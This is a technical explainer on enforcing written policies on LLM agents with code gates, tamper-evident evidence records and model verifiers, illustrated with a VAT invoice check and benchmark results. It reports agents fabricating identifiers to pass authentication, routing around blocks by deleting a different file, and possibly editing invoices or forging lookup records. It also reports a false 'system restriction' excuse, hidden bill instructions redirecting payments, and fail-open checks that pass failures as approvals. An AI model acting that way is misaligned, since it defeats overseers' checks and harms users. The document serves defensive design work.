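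Even after a correct call, the model may ignore the result. Soni's figures suggest that forcing the call would cut the share of skipped or ignored lookups from about 20% to about 6% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but only from 51% to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. This estimate assumes that models ignore the results of forced calls as often as the results of calls they make without being forced.

### A gate that searches the log

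The harness runs every tool call, so it can keep a log of what the agent requested and what came back. A gate uses this log to decide whether a proposed action may run. For the August invoice, the gate would release the payment only if the log contains an entry that meets all of these conditions:

- The tool was the official rate table.
- The request was for Estonia's standard rate on 14 August 2025.
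- The lookup returned a rate and not an error.
- The lookup is recent enough.

If there is no record of the required lookup, the gate blocks the payment and reports to the model what is missing. The model cannot release the invoice until it has made the lookup. Unlike a forced call, the gate works with any model and still allows the model to reason first. It also catches a lookup request with the wrong date if it takes the time of supply from the invoice and not from the model.

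A gate that checked only for the tool's name would be much weaker, since a lookup for a different invoice would satisfy it. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a language for writing more precise rules about the order of calls. Software checks these rules against each recorded call and its response.

The gate also has to cover every route to the outcome. If the harness treats the sentence "the invoice is valid" as permission to pay, the gate must check that sentence too, because no tool call precedes the payment.

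### Windows and air conditioning

In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (August 2026), Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic apply gates of this kind to a car's voice assistant. They entered the system in CAR-bench, a competition in which an assistant serves a simulated driver and has to follow a written policy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the reported test, drafts each reply and the accompanying tool calls. The harness checks the draft before anything reaches the car or the driver, and returns any problems to the model for revision.

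At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the policy into rules, some of which the harness can apply automatically. One policy sentence requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The resulting rule has four main parts:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A call that turns on the air conditioning |
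| Required observation | The positions of the windows |
| Condition | A window is more than 20% open |
| Required action | Close that window |

Suppose that the driver asks for air conditioning and the model drafts a single call to turn it on. Put together, the paper's examples go like this:

1. The draft triggers the rule. A gate called gather-before-act searches the log for a reading of the window positions and finds none. It holds the draft and tells the model to read the positions first. This gate can only ask for readings, never for actions that change something.
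2. The model makes the call. The driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%.
3. The model again drafts a call to turn on the air conditioning. The harness works out what state the car would be in afterwards and finds two windows above 20%. It returns the two closing calls, ready to copy, along with the readings that make them necessary.
4. The model adds both calls to the draft. The harness simulates them, finds no window above 20%, and lets all three calls run.

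Simulating the draft also catches problems that the draft would cause. If the model had proposed opening every window to 50% and turning on the air conditioning, the harness would have returned a request to close the windows, even though some were shut at the time of the reading.

A second gate stops the model from using identifiers it has invented. When a draft call contains a destination code, such as "loc_lux_222378", the gate checks whether an earlier tool call returned that code and blocks the call if none did. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that models made up user identifiers to get past a required authentication step. The gate would still allow a code that an earlier result had returned for a different place.

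The same rule could apply to tax rates, provided the gate accepts only values that came from the rate table. A gate that accepted any number from the model's input would accept the wrong 22%, because it appears in the invoice text.

A third gate checks that claimed actions took place. If the draft reply to the driver includes "I have closed all windows", the gate searches the log and the draft for the closing calls and rejects the reply if it finds none. However, a call in the log does not prove that the windows closed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that a tool call may have an unclear outcome, for example when it times out, and proposes checking the resulting state after each call.

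Another gate checks that a lookup matches the date or time the question is about. If a driver asks whether a charging station will still be open when they arrive at 20:00, the agent needs the station's opening hours, so the gate rejects a search that only lists stations open now. Checking a June invoice against August's tax rate would be the same mistake.

### Better single tries, little more consistency

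The organisers tested the system on 30 hidden tasks with three tries at each:

| Measure | Bouchekir and colleagues | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 66.7% (20 tasks) | 60.0% (18 tasks) |
| Success on at least one of three tries | 80.0% (24 tasks) | 66.7% (20 tasks) |
| Success on all three tries | 53.3% (16 tasks) | 50.0% (15 tasks) |
| Tokens per try | 362,000 | 82,000 |
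| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The system used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and solved one more task on all three tries. It tied with two others for ninth place out of 21 entries. With so few tasks, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance. Bouchekir and colleagues did not report results with individual gates switched off, so the contribution of gather-before-act alone is unknown.

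With the gates, eight tasks succeeded on some tries but not others, compared with five for the baseline. Bouchekir and colleagues say consistency barely improved because the model writes a different draft each time and the gates have no effect on mistakes outside their rules. Suppose the gates turn a task that always failed into one that succeeds half the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries rises from 0% to 87.5%, but its chance of succeeding on all three rises only to 12.5%.

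The results by task type fit this explanation. The system did best on ten tasks that tested whether the assistant would admit that something was unavailable, solving seven on all three tries and all ten at least once. Code can check most of what matters in these tasks, such as whether an identifier appeared in an earlier result. The system did worst on ten tasks with ambiguous requests, solving only four on all three tries. Code can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether the request was unclear enough to need a question. In the harness, a second language model makes that judgement.

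Results for other gates also vary by task. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a system that uses code and a model's judgement to check selected actions before they run. Across eleven agents, the system consistently improved results on telecom support tasks and a function-calling benchmark, but results on airline bookings were mixed.

The in-car system also allows exceptions that a developer should not copy for payments. If a gate crashes, the harness ignores it. If the model's revisions keep removing an action that the gates require, the harness drops the finding and relaxes gather-before-act for the rest of the turn. After a fixed number of revisions, the model gets one more attempt to fix any remaining problems, and in the published algorithm the harness releases that version without checking it again. A voice assistant has to give the driver some reply, but an invoice can wait for a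 person, so its gate should block the payment whenever the check fails or cannot run.

### Evidence records

The log might show a correct lookup while the verdict relies on something else, or on nothing. An evidence record ties the verdict to one particular observation. The harness writes the record when the lookup runs and gives it a number, and the model has to cite that number in its verdict. For the August invoice, it might look like this:

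| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4817 |
| Task | Check of invoice 311, first run |
| Request | Rate table: Estonia, standard rate, 14 August 2025 |
| Result | 24%, in force from 1 July 2025 |
| Time of lookup | 20 August 2025, 10:42 |
| Checksum | A short code calculated from the fields above |

The checksum reveals later changes, because editing any field would produce a different code. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a harness for robots that uses similar records. Each piece of evidence has a source, a time and a checksum or file reference, and the harness rejects evidence gathered for an outdated version of the task. A component's report that it has finished can be part of the evidence but is never enough by itself.

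The record should contain the result as well as a link to the rate table, because the table may have changed by the time somebody asks why the agent paid. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) also recommends keeping what the system relied on when it made the decision.

*Between Spark and Silicon* states the general requirement for accepting a piece of work. Leaving out its separate conditions on approvals and protected items, *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) requires that

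for every r in M there is an e in E such that e concerns r and Valid(e), Fresh(e) and Authentic(e) all hold,

where M is the set of mandatory checks and E is the set of evidence. For the VAT agent, M could contain a single check, that the rate matches the table for the time of supply. Record 4817 is valid if it answers that question, fresh if it is recent enough, and authentic if it came from a real lookup.

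The harness has to write the records because a model can produce text in any format, including a convincing record of a lookup that never happened. *Between Spark and Silicon* therefore recommends that the agent have no write access to the outcomes of checks and no way to forge a checker's output, though it does not test these requirements.

The harness also has information that the model lacks. A command that the model requested may never run, and its output may not reach the model in full. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, therefore record the harness's internal operations as well as the model's conversation, because the conversation alone would not reveal either problem.

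The gate that reads the records should also be outside the agent. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes one for software projects that accepts evidence only if an authorised signer has signed it, recalculates the checksum of every log the evidence cites, and blocks the change if anything is missing or does not match. It also warns that GitHub counts a required check as passed when the check reports "skipped". An evidence check there therefore has to report a failure when it finds no evidence.

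In *Janus* (2026), a gate never contacts an outside system while it decides. The software first records any answer from a person or another program in a log, and the gate decides from that log. An auditor can therefore repeat the decision later with the same inputs.

Such protection still seems uncommon. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour and found few that reported logs protected against tampering. It also distinguishes evidence that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. Record 4817 proves that the harness read 24% for the right date. The record supports rejecting the August invoice, but a model can cite it and still approve the invoice.

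### An agent that reads 24% and approves 22%

Suppose that the agent does exactly this. It looks up the right rate for the right date, cites record 4817, states that the record gives 24%, and concludes that the invoice at 22% is valid. Li, Krishnan and Padman saw models fail in much this way with customer records. The harness could apply these checks to the run:

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
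| Did the model call the rate table? | Yes | Pass |
| Does the log contain a recent lookup for Estonia and 14 August? | Yes, record 4817 | Pass |
| Is the cited record authentic? | Yes, the harness wrote it | Pass |
| Does the rate that the model quotes match the record? | Yes, both are 24% | Pass |
| Does the rate on the invoice match the record? | No, 22% and 24% | Fail |

An instruction or a forced call covers at most the first line. A gate over the log adds the second, and evidence records add the third and fourth. Only the last line catches this agent, though the fourth would catch a model that misreported the record as 22%.

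Afoud and Wu (2026) state in *VReAct* that a gate passes any error its rule does not cover. Their own system checks that the agent's answer appears somewhere in its tool results. That check would reject an approval based on 22% if the lookup had returned only 24%, but would accept it if the lookup had returned the whole rate table, which also contains 22%. In a pilot with a small model, simple coded checks of this kind accounted for eight of the nine corrections. The two versions without checks answered none of ten questions before running out of steps or tokens, while the best version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot covered only five different questions and mainly measured whether the agent stopped properly, rather than its accuracy.

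The in-car system would catch the equivalent mistake with the windows. A model that read window positions of 25% and 100% and then turned on the air conditioning without closing anything would satisfy gather-before-act, because the reading is in the log. The harness would still stop the draft, because it compares the positions with the 20% limit itself. It can do this only for policy sentences that the system has turned into executable rules. Those rules compare a reading with a fixed threshold, so the VAT agent would need a slightly different rule that compares the invoice's rate with the one the lookup returned. The harness could then check whether the two rates match without relying on the model.

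## Letting code read the record and decide

The harness compares the two rates without the model. It reads the record, checks the proposed action against it, and allows or blocks the action regardless of the model's conclusion.

### The VAT check as code

For incoming invoices, the harness could run this check whenever the model asks to release a payment:

```
on release_payment(invoice_id):

    invoice = read_invoice(invoice_id)
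    row = read_rate_table(country  = invoice.supplier_country,
                          category = invoice.vat_category,
                          date     = invoice.time_of_supply)

    if the read failed or row is empty:
        block("No rate found. Held for a person.")

    if invoice.vat_rate != row.rate:
        block("The invoice and the rate table differ.", invoice.vat_rate, row.rate)

    if invoice.vat_amount != round(invoice.net_amount * row.rate, 2):
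        block("The VAT amount does not match the rate.")

    allow()
```

Each "block" stops the payment, returns the message to the model and ends the check. For the August invoice, the code reads 22% from the invoice and 24% from the table, so it blocks the payment even if the model has just called the invoice valid. A corrected invoice with 24% and €240 passes. A 22% invoice for goods dispatched in June 2025 also passes, because the code looks up the rate for the time of supply. If a tester changes the August rate in the table to 26%, the corrected invoice no longer passes, whatever the model learned in training.

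The check depends on the invoice fields being right. An electronic invoice has a separate field for each value. If the invoice is a scanned letter and the model types in the fields, a bad invoice can still pass if the model enters 24% where the letter has 22%. The code also has to derive the time of supply from the dispatch and payment dates.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) already provides a small language for writing rules of this shape. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. But many developers leave simple checks to the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agents and found 268 requirements that code could have checked but that appeared only in a prompt. One trading agent's prompt asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names,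 but the agent's code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

### Showing the record and enforcing it

A developer might hope that an accurate record in the prompt would be enough. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated purchasing projects. The agent had to carry out each step once, only on request and only after the steps it depended on, and had to skip steps that the user had cancelled. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, without written reasoning, completed a whole project with no mistakes:

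| What the agent received | Projects without mistakes |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

In one project, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. When the model reasoned before each turn, the gaps between setups narrowed, and the last two no longer differed significantly. The 98% mostly reflects the gate, because Zhang and colleagues calculated that a program that attempted every requested step would score 99% with the gate in place.

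### A gate in the harness or a check inside the tool

The VAT check could also go inside the payment tool, which would then return an error for a wrong rate no matter who called it. The two places have different strengths:

| | Gate in the harness | Check inside the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add it | The agent's developer | The owner of the payment system |
| Which payments it covers | Those requested through that harness | Those from every agent, script and person using the tool |
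| What it can read | The conversation, the log and any record the harness can reach | Usually the request and the system's own records |
| Can the check and the write be one operation? | Usually not | Yes, if the record is in the same database |

A company that owns the payment system should normally put the rule there, because a second agent with a different harness would otherwise bypass it. Combining the check and the write also prevents the record from changing between them. A gate is the practical choice when someone else owns the tool, or when the rule depends on something the tool cannot read, such as whether the customer agreed.

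### Four gates and 50 airline tasks

Gates matter most with tools that carry out any well-formed request. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu measured the effect of gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. Success depends on the final state of the booking database. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, in 78% of the failures the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

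The researchers wrote four gates:

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flown flights protect |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing bags |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session |

Before a tool changes anything, the harness runs the gates in order. Each gate is ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the current state but cannot change anything. The first gate to reject the call stops it, and the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result.

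| Agent | Without gates | With gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 5 tries per task | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, 15 new tries per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2, 5 tries per task | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The second row is a replication with new random seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck in the first set of runs. But it used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates for that policy, so it does not show how well the gates would work on other tasks. Nobody has replicated the gpt-5.2 result, and its interval nearly reaches zero. That model still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates stopped at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs.

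Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked a call. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Consistency improved more than average success, with the share of tasks solved on all five tries rising from 8% to 26%.

In one task the customer gives false information, including a false time, to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents using gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 solved it at most once in 16 tries without gates and all 16 times with them, because the cancellation gate takes the facts from the database rather than from the customer. Repeating the rule in the prompt would probably not have helped, since the agent had the right rule but the wrong facts. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would work as well as gates against ordinary violations.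 Some of the gain may also come from the reasons the gates return, which hint at what the agent should do next.

Two later tests used the same airline tasks. A gate that Zhang and colleagues built from the policy raised Qwen3-235B's score from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller Qwen model that rarely broke the rules. In the other test, a system called NOMOS produced a similar gain. All three results come from one policy and one set of tasks.

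### How often each gate was right

Reddy and colleagues audited every rejection, including those from a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, which they left out of the main test. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the blocked call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
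| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and stopped two wrong ones. It is as deterministic as the cancellation gate, so it repeats its mistakes whenever the same situation arises. The researchers removed each of the five gates in turn, and success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. The total gain of 12 points is therefore a poor measure of the other gates, and a developer who looked only at that total would have kept the faulty baggage gate.

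The audit covers only rejections, so it misses forbidden calls that a gate let through. A developer can find both kinds of error by running a new gate for a while without letting it block any calls and having a person review a sample of its verdicts.

### Where the tools already enforced the rules

As a control, Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks from the same benchmark. The retail tools already check many conditions themselves. For example, a request to cancel an order that is no longer pending returns an error and changes nothing. With gates, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference within chance. Most of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On a separate function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked requests against the tools' definitions never blocked anything in 200 tasks.

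Tools rarely enforce the whole policy, though. In the NOMOS retail test, an agent without a gate broke at least one rule in 30.8% of its changes, despite the tools' own checks. Most of the gate's rejections in that test were for acting before the customer had confirmed, which the tools do not check.

### Compiling a written policy into gates

Writing gates by hand takes time, and a company policy may contain dozens of rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that produces the gates from the policy document in four steps:

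1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to pick each condition from a fixed list, for which a person has already written the code that tests it. The model does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that most of the attempts agree on.
3. Code compares each candidate with the list of available tools and their inputs, and repairs or discards candidates that cannot work.
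4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool while the booking is in basic economy. During a conversation, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's own statement that the customer has agreed has no effect.

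The third step was essential. One retail clause requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer was identified, so no conversation could have started. Another rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work.

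A rule can also pass those checks and be wrong. In a third subject area, the policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Developers can test any new gate against past work this way.

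With the finished gates, the share of changes that broke an airline rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. In retail it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, but its success on a single try rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, so it was not merely doing less. The single-try gain is within the range of chance, while the gain on repeated tries is clearer. Retail success barely changed. Corners, the company behind NOMOS, has published the rules but not the program, so others cannot rerun the gate.

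### Code or a second model as the verifier

The main alternative is to have another model read the conversation and approve or reject each change. Yu and colleagues built a verifier of this type and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks:

| | No check | NOMOS gate | Model as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Success on all five tries | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
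| Extra model calls in 250 runs | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per run | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

The differences in success rate between the gate and the verifier could be due to chance. But with a local model as the verifier, the rate of success on all five tries was only 16%, significantly lower than with the gate.

Their audit gives another reason to prefer code for simple facts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 changes and examined 77 cases where it disagreed with the hand-written rules. In 30 of them, the model got a fact wrong that could be checked against the transcript. Four times it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour limit. Most of the other disagreements came from reading the policy differently, for example on whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes.

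Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, make the case for the model. They estimate that about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance or the customer confirmed after seeing a summary. They compared their model verifier with ToolGuard, which uses code that sees the proposed call but not the conversation. The table gives the share of the 50 airline tasks solved on all four tries:

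| Agent | No check | ToolGuard (code) | PolicyGuard (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard hurt two of the three agents because it blocked legitimate changes. On tasks that required a change, Claude's score fell from 50% to 19%.

Each team's method did well in its own test, but the results are compatible. ToolGuard cannot check whether the customer agreed. The NOMOS gate reads the customer's messages, but crudely. In one test it refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because the request contained none of the verbs on its list. Checking the VAT rate requires nothing from the conversation, so a model verifier would add cost and a new source of error.

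### Rules that need judgement and rules that are wrong

Some validation questions can't be settled by looking up a value in a record. The rate table lists Estonia's rate for accommodation, but somebody still has to decide whether a supplier's "event package" is accommodation. If a model decides and the gate enforces its decision, the gate also enforces the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues saw this on a second benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text that a task had become due. A smaller Qwen agent did worse when a gate enforced a model's judgement on that question than it did with the plain conversation.

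Translating written rules into code introduces errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules in the AgentSpec language for agents in simulated homes, 96% of the rules' warnings were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangers. The NOMOS compiler found no rules in two of the airline policy's eight sections. A gate gives no sign that a rule is missing, so a person has to compare the finished rules with the policy.

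Comparing one set of rules with another may miss a mistake that both contain. The NOMOS rule for basic economy blocked customers from upgrading their cabin, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they blocked every one of those upgrades too. Yu and colleagues noticed the mistake only when they went back to the policy text.

An error in the record can affect as many decisions as an error in the rule. If somebody types 42% into the rate table instead of 24%, the gate blocks every correct invoice for that period. A sudden rise in rejections would expose this quickly, but a typing error that happened to match a supplier's mistake would go unnoticed.

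Outsiders can sometimes write to the record too. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent that read bills with hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. Together with two other rules, on passwords and unrequested changes, it cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. But in eight of 288 runs, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and sent money to somebody already in the history. The researchers warn that an attacker could enter the history by paying the user first, much as an attacker can register a package name on PyPI. The payment rule also blocked a legitimate payment to an account whose number appeared only in the bill. A similar set of rules for a workplace chat agent cut its success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks often involve channels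 and links that the user has not named.

### After a rejection

A gate can stop a wrong action but cannot supply the right one. In one airline task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five tries. In a milder case from a NOMOS transcript, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the request over a formatting error. The agent tried again, and the gate blocked it because each confirmation covers only one attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it blamed a "system restriction" and passed the customer to a person.

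Sometimes a blocked agent tries something else. In a different NOMOS test, the gate blocked an agent from deleting the file the user had specified, and the agent deleted another file instead. In the VAT example, an agent that could edit invoices might change 22% to 24% to get the payment through. The harness should therefore keep the supplier's original invoice where the model can't edit it.

*The Verifier Tax* reports the most pessimistic figures. A model checked the actions of two small agents and intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden ones, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The agents were already weak, completing only 21.3% of tasks when nothing interrupted them. That figure fell to 18.7% when the verifier's rejections were the only interruptions and to 7.7% when tool errors also occurred, so rejections alone explain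 little of the failure. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study.

A useful rejection message identifies the problem and what the agent may do next. The PolicyGuard verifier, for example, names the missing step or the question to ask the customer. Recovering from a rejection matters less for an invoice than in a live conversation, because the payment can wait until the supplier sends a correction.

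### Allowing or blocking when the lookup fails

A gate may fail because the rate table is offline or because the gate itself crashes. Engineers call a gate "fail-open" if it then lets the action through and "fail-closed" if it blocks the action. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a bug in a gate cannot stop legitimate work. That suits an experiment, but in a payment system it makes a broken check look the same as a passed one.

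The choice depends on what a delay costs, by the same reasoning that decides whether a lookup is worth making. With p as the probability that an unchecked action is wrong, L as the loss if it is, and d as the cost of holding it until the lookup works, the gate should block when

p × L > d.

If three invoices in 100 carry a wrong rate and each error costs €400, releasing an unchecked invoice has an expected cost of €12. Holding it for an hour costs almost nothing, so the gate should block it. If the invoice is about to incur a €50 late fee, releasing it is cheaper. The 3% estimate assumes that the lookup fails by accident. Someone who can make it fail on purpose can disable a fail-open gate and then choose which invoices to send.

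The wording of a rule can determine what happens when a lookup returns nothing. NOMOS has two kinds of rule, and they treat a missing fact differently. "Block the payment if the rates differ" lets the payment through when the table returns nothing, because the code has found no difference. "Allow the payment only if the rates match" blocks it. This is easy to miss because the two rules give the same result whenever the lookup works. The pseudocode above avoids the problem by testing for a failed read first.

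In 30 of the 40 agents they studied, Weng and colleagues found code that continued with a default after the model gave an invalid reply. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, an optional safety feature asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later checks would have blocked the call after a crash, but they are never triggered because the feature has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval. In another agent, Skyvern, the code computed a decision to deny an action but never read it. Developers should therefore test a gate with the record switched off and confirm that the action stops.

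After a failed read, a gate can try again or use a stored copy of the table that is recent enough for the date in question. It should also report "the table has no such rate" separately from "the table could not be read", since waiting will fix only the second.

### What is left for the model

Even when code decides whether the rate on an invoice is right, the model still handles most of the processing. It can read a scanned letter and fill in the fields, suggest a tax category for the goods, and find the delivery note that establishes the time of supply. If the code rejects the invoice, the model can explain the mismatch to a colleague and draft a request for a corrected one.

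Some of these outputs feed the gate, so they need checks too. Code can test whether the extracted amounts add up and whether the delivery date matches the warehouse record, but not whether "event package" means accommodation, so a person should review doubtful categories. A second model can help with conditions that depend on a conversation, provided it can only add rejections and never overrule the code. Then a persuasive but wrong argument that Estonia's rate is still 22% has no effect on the payment.
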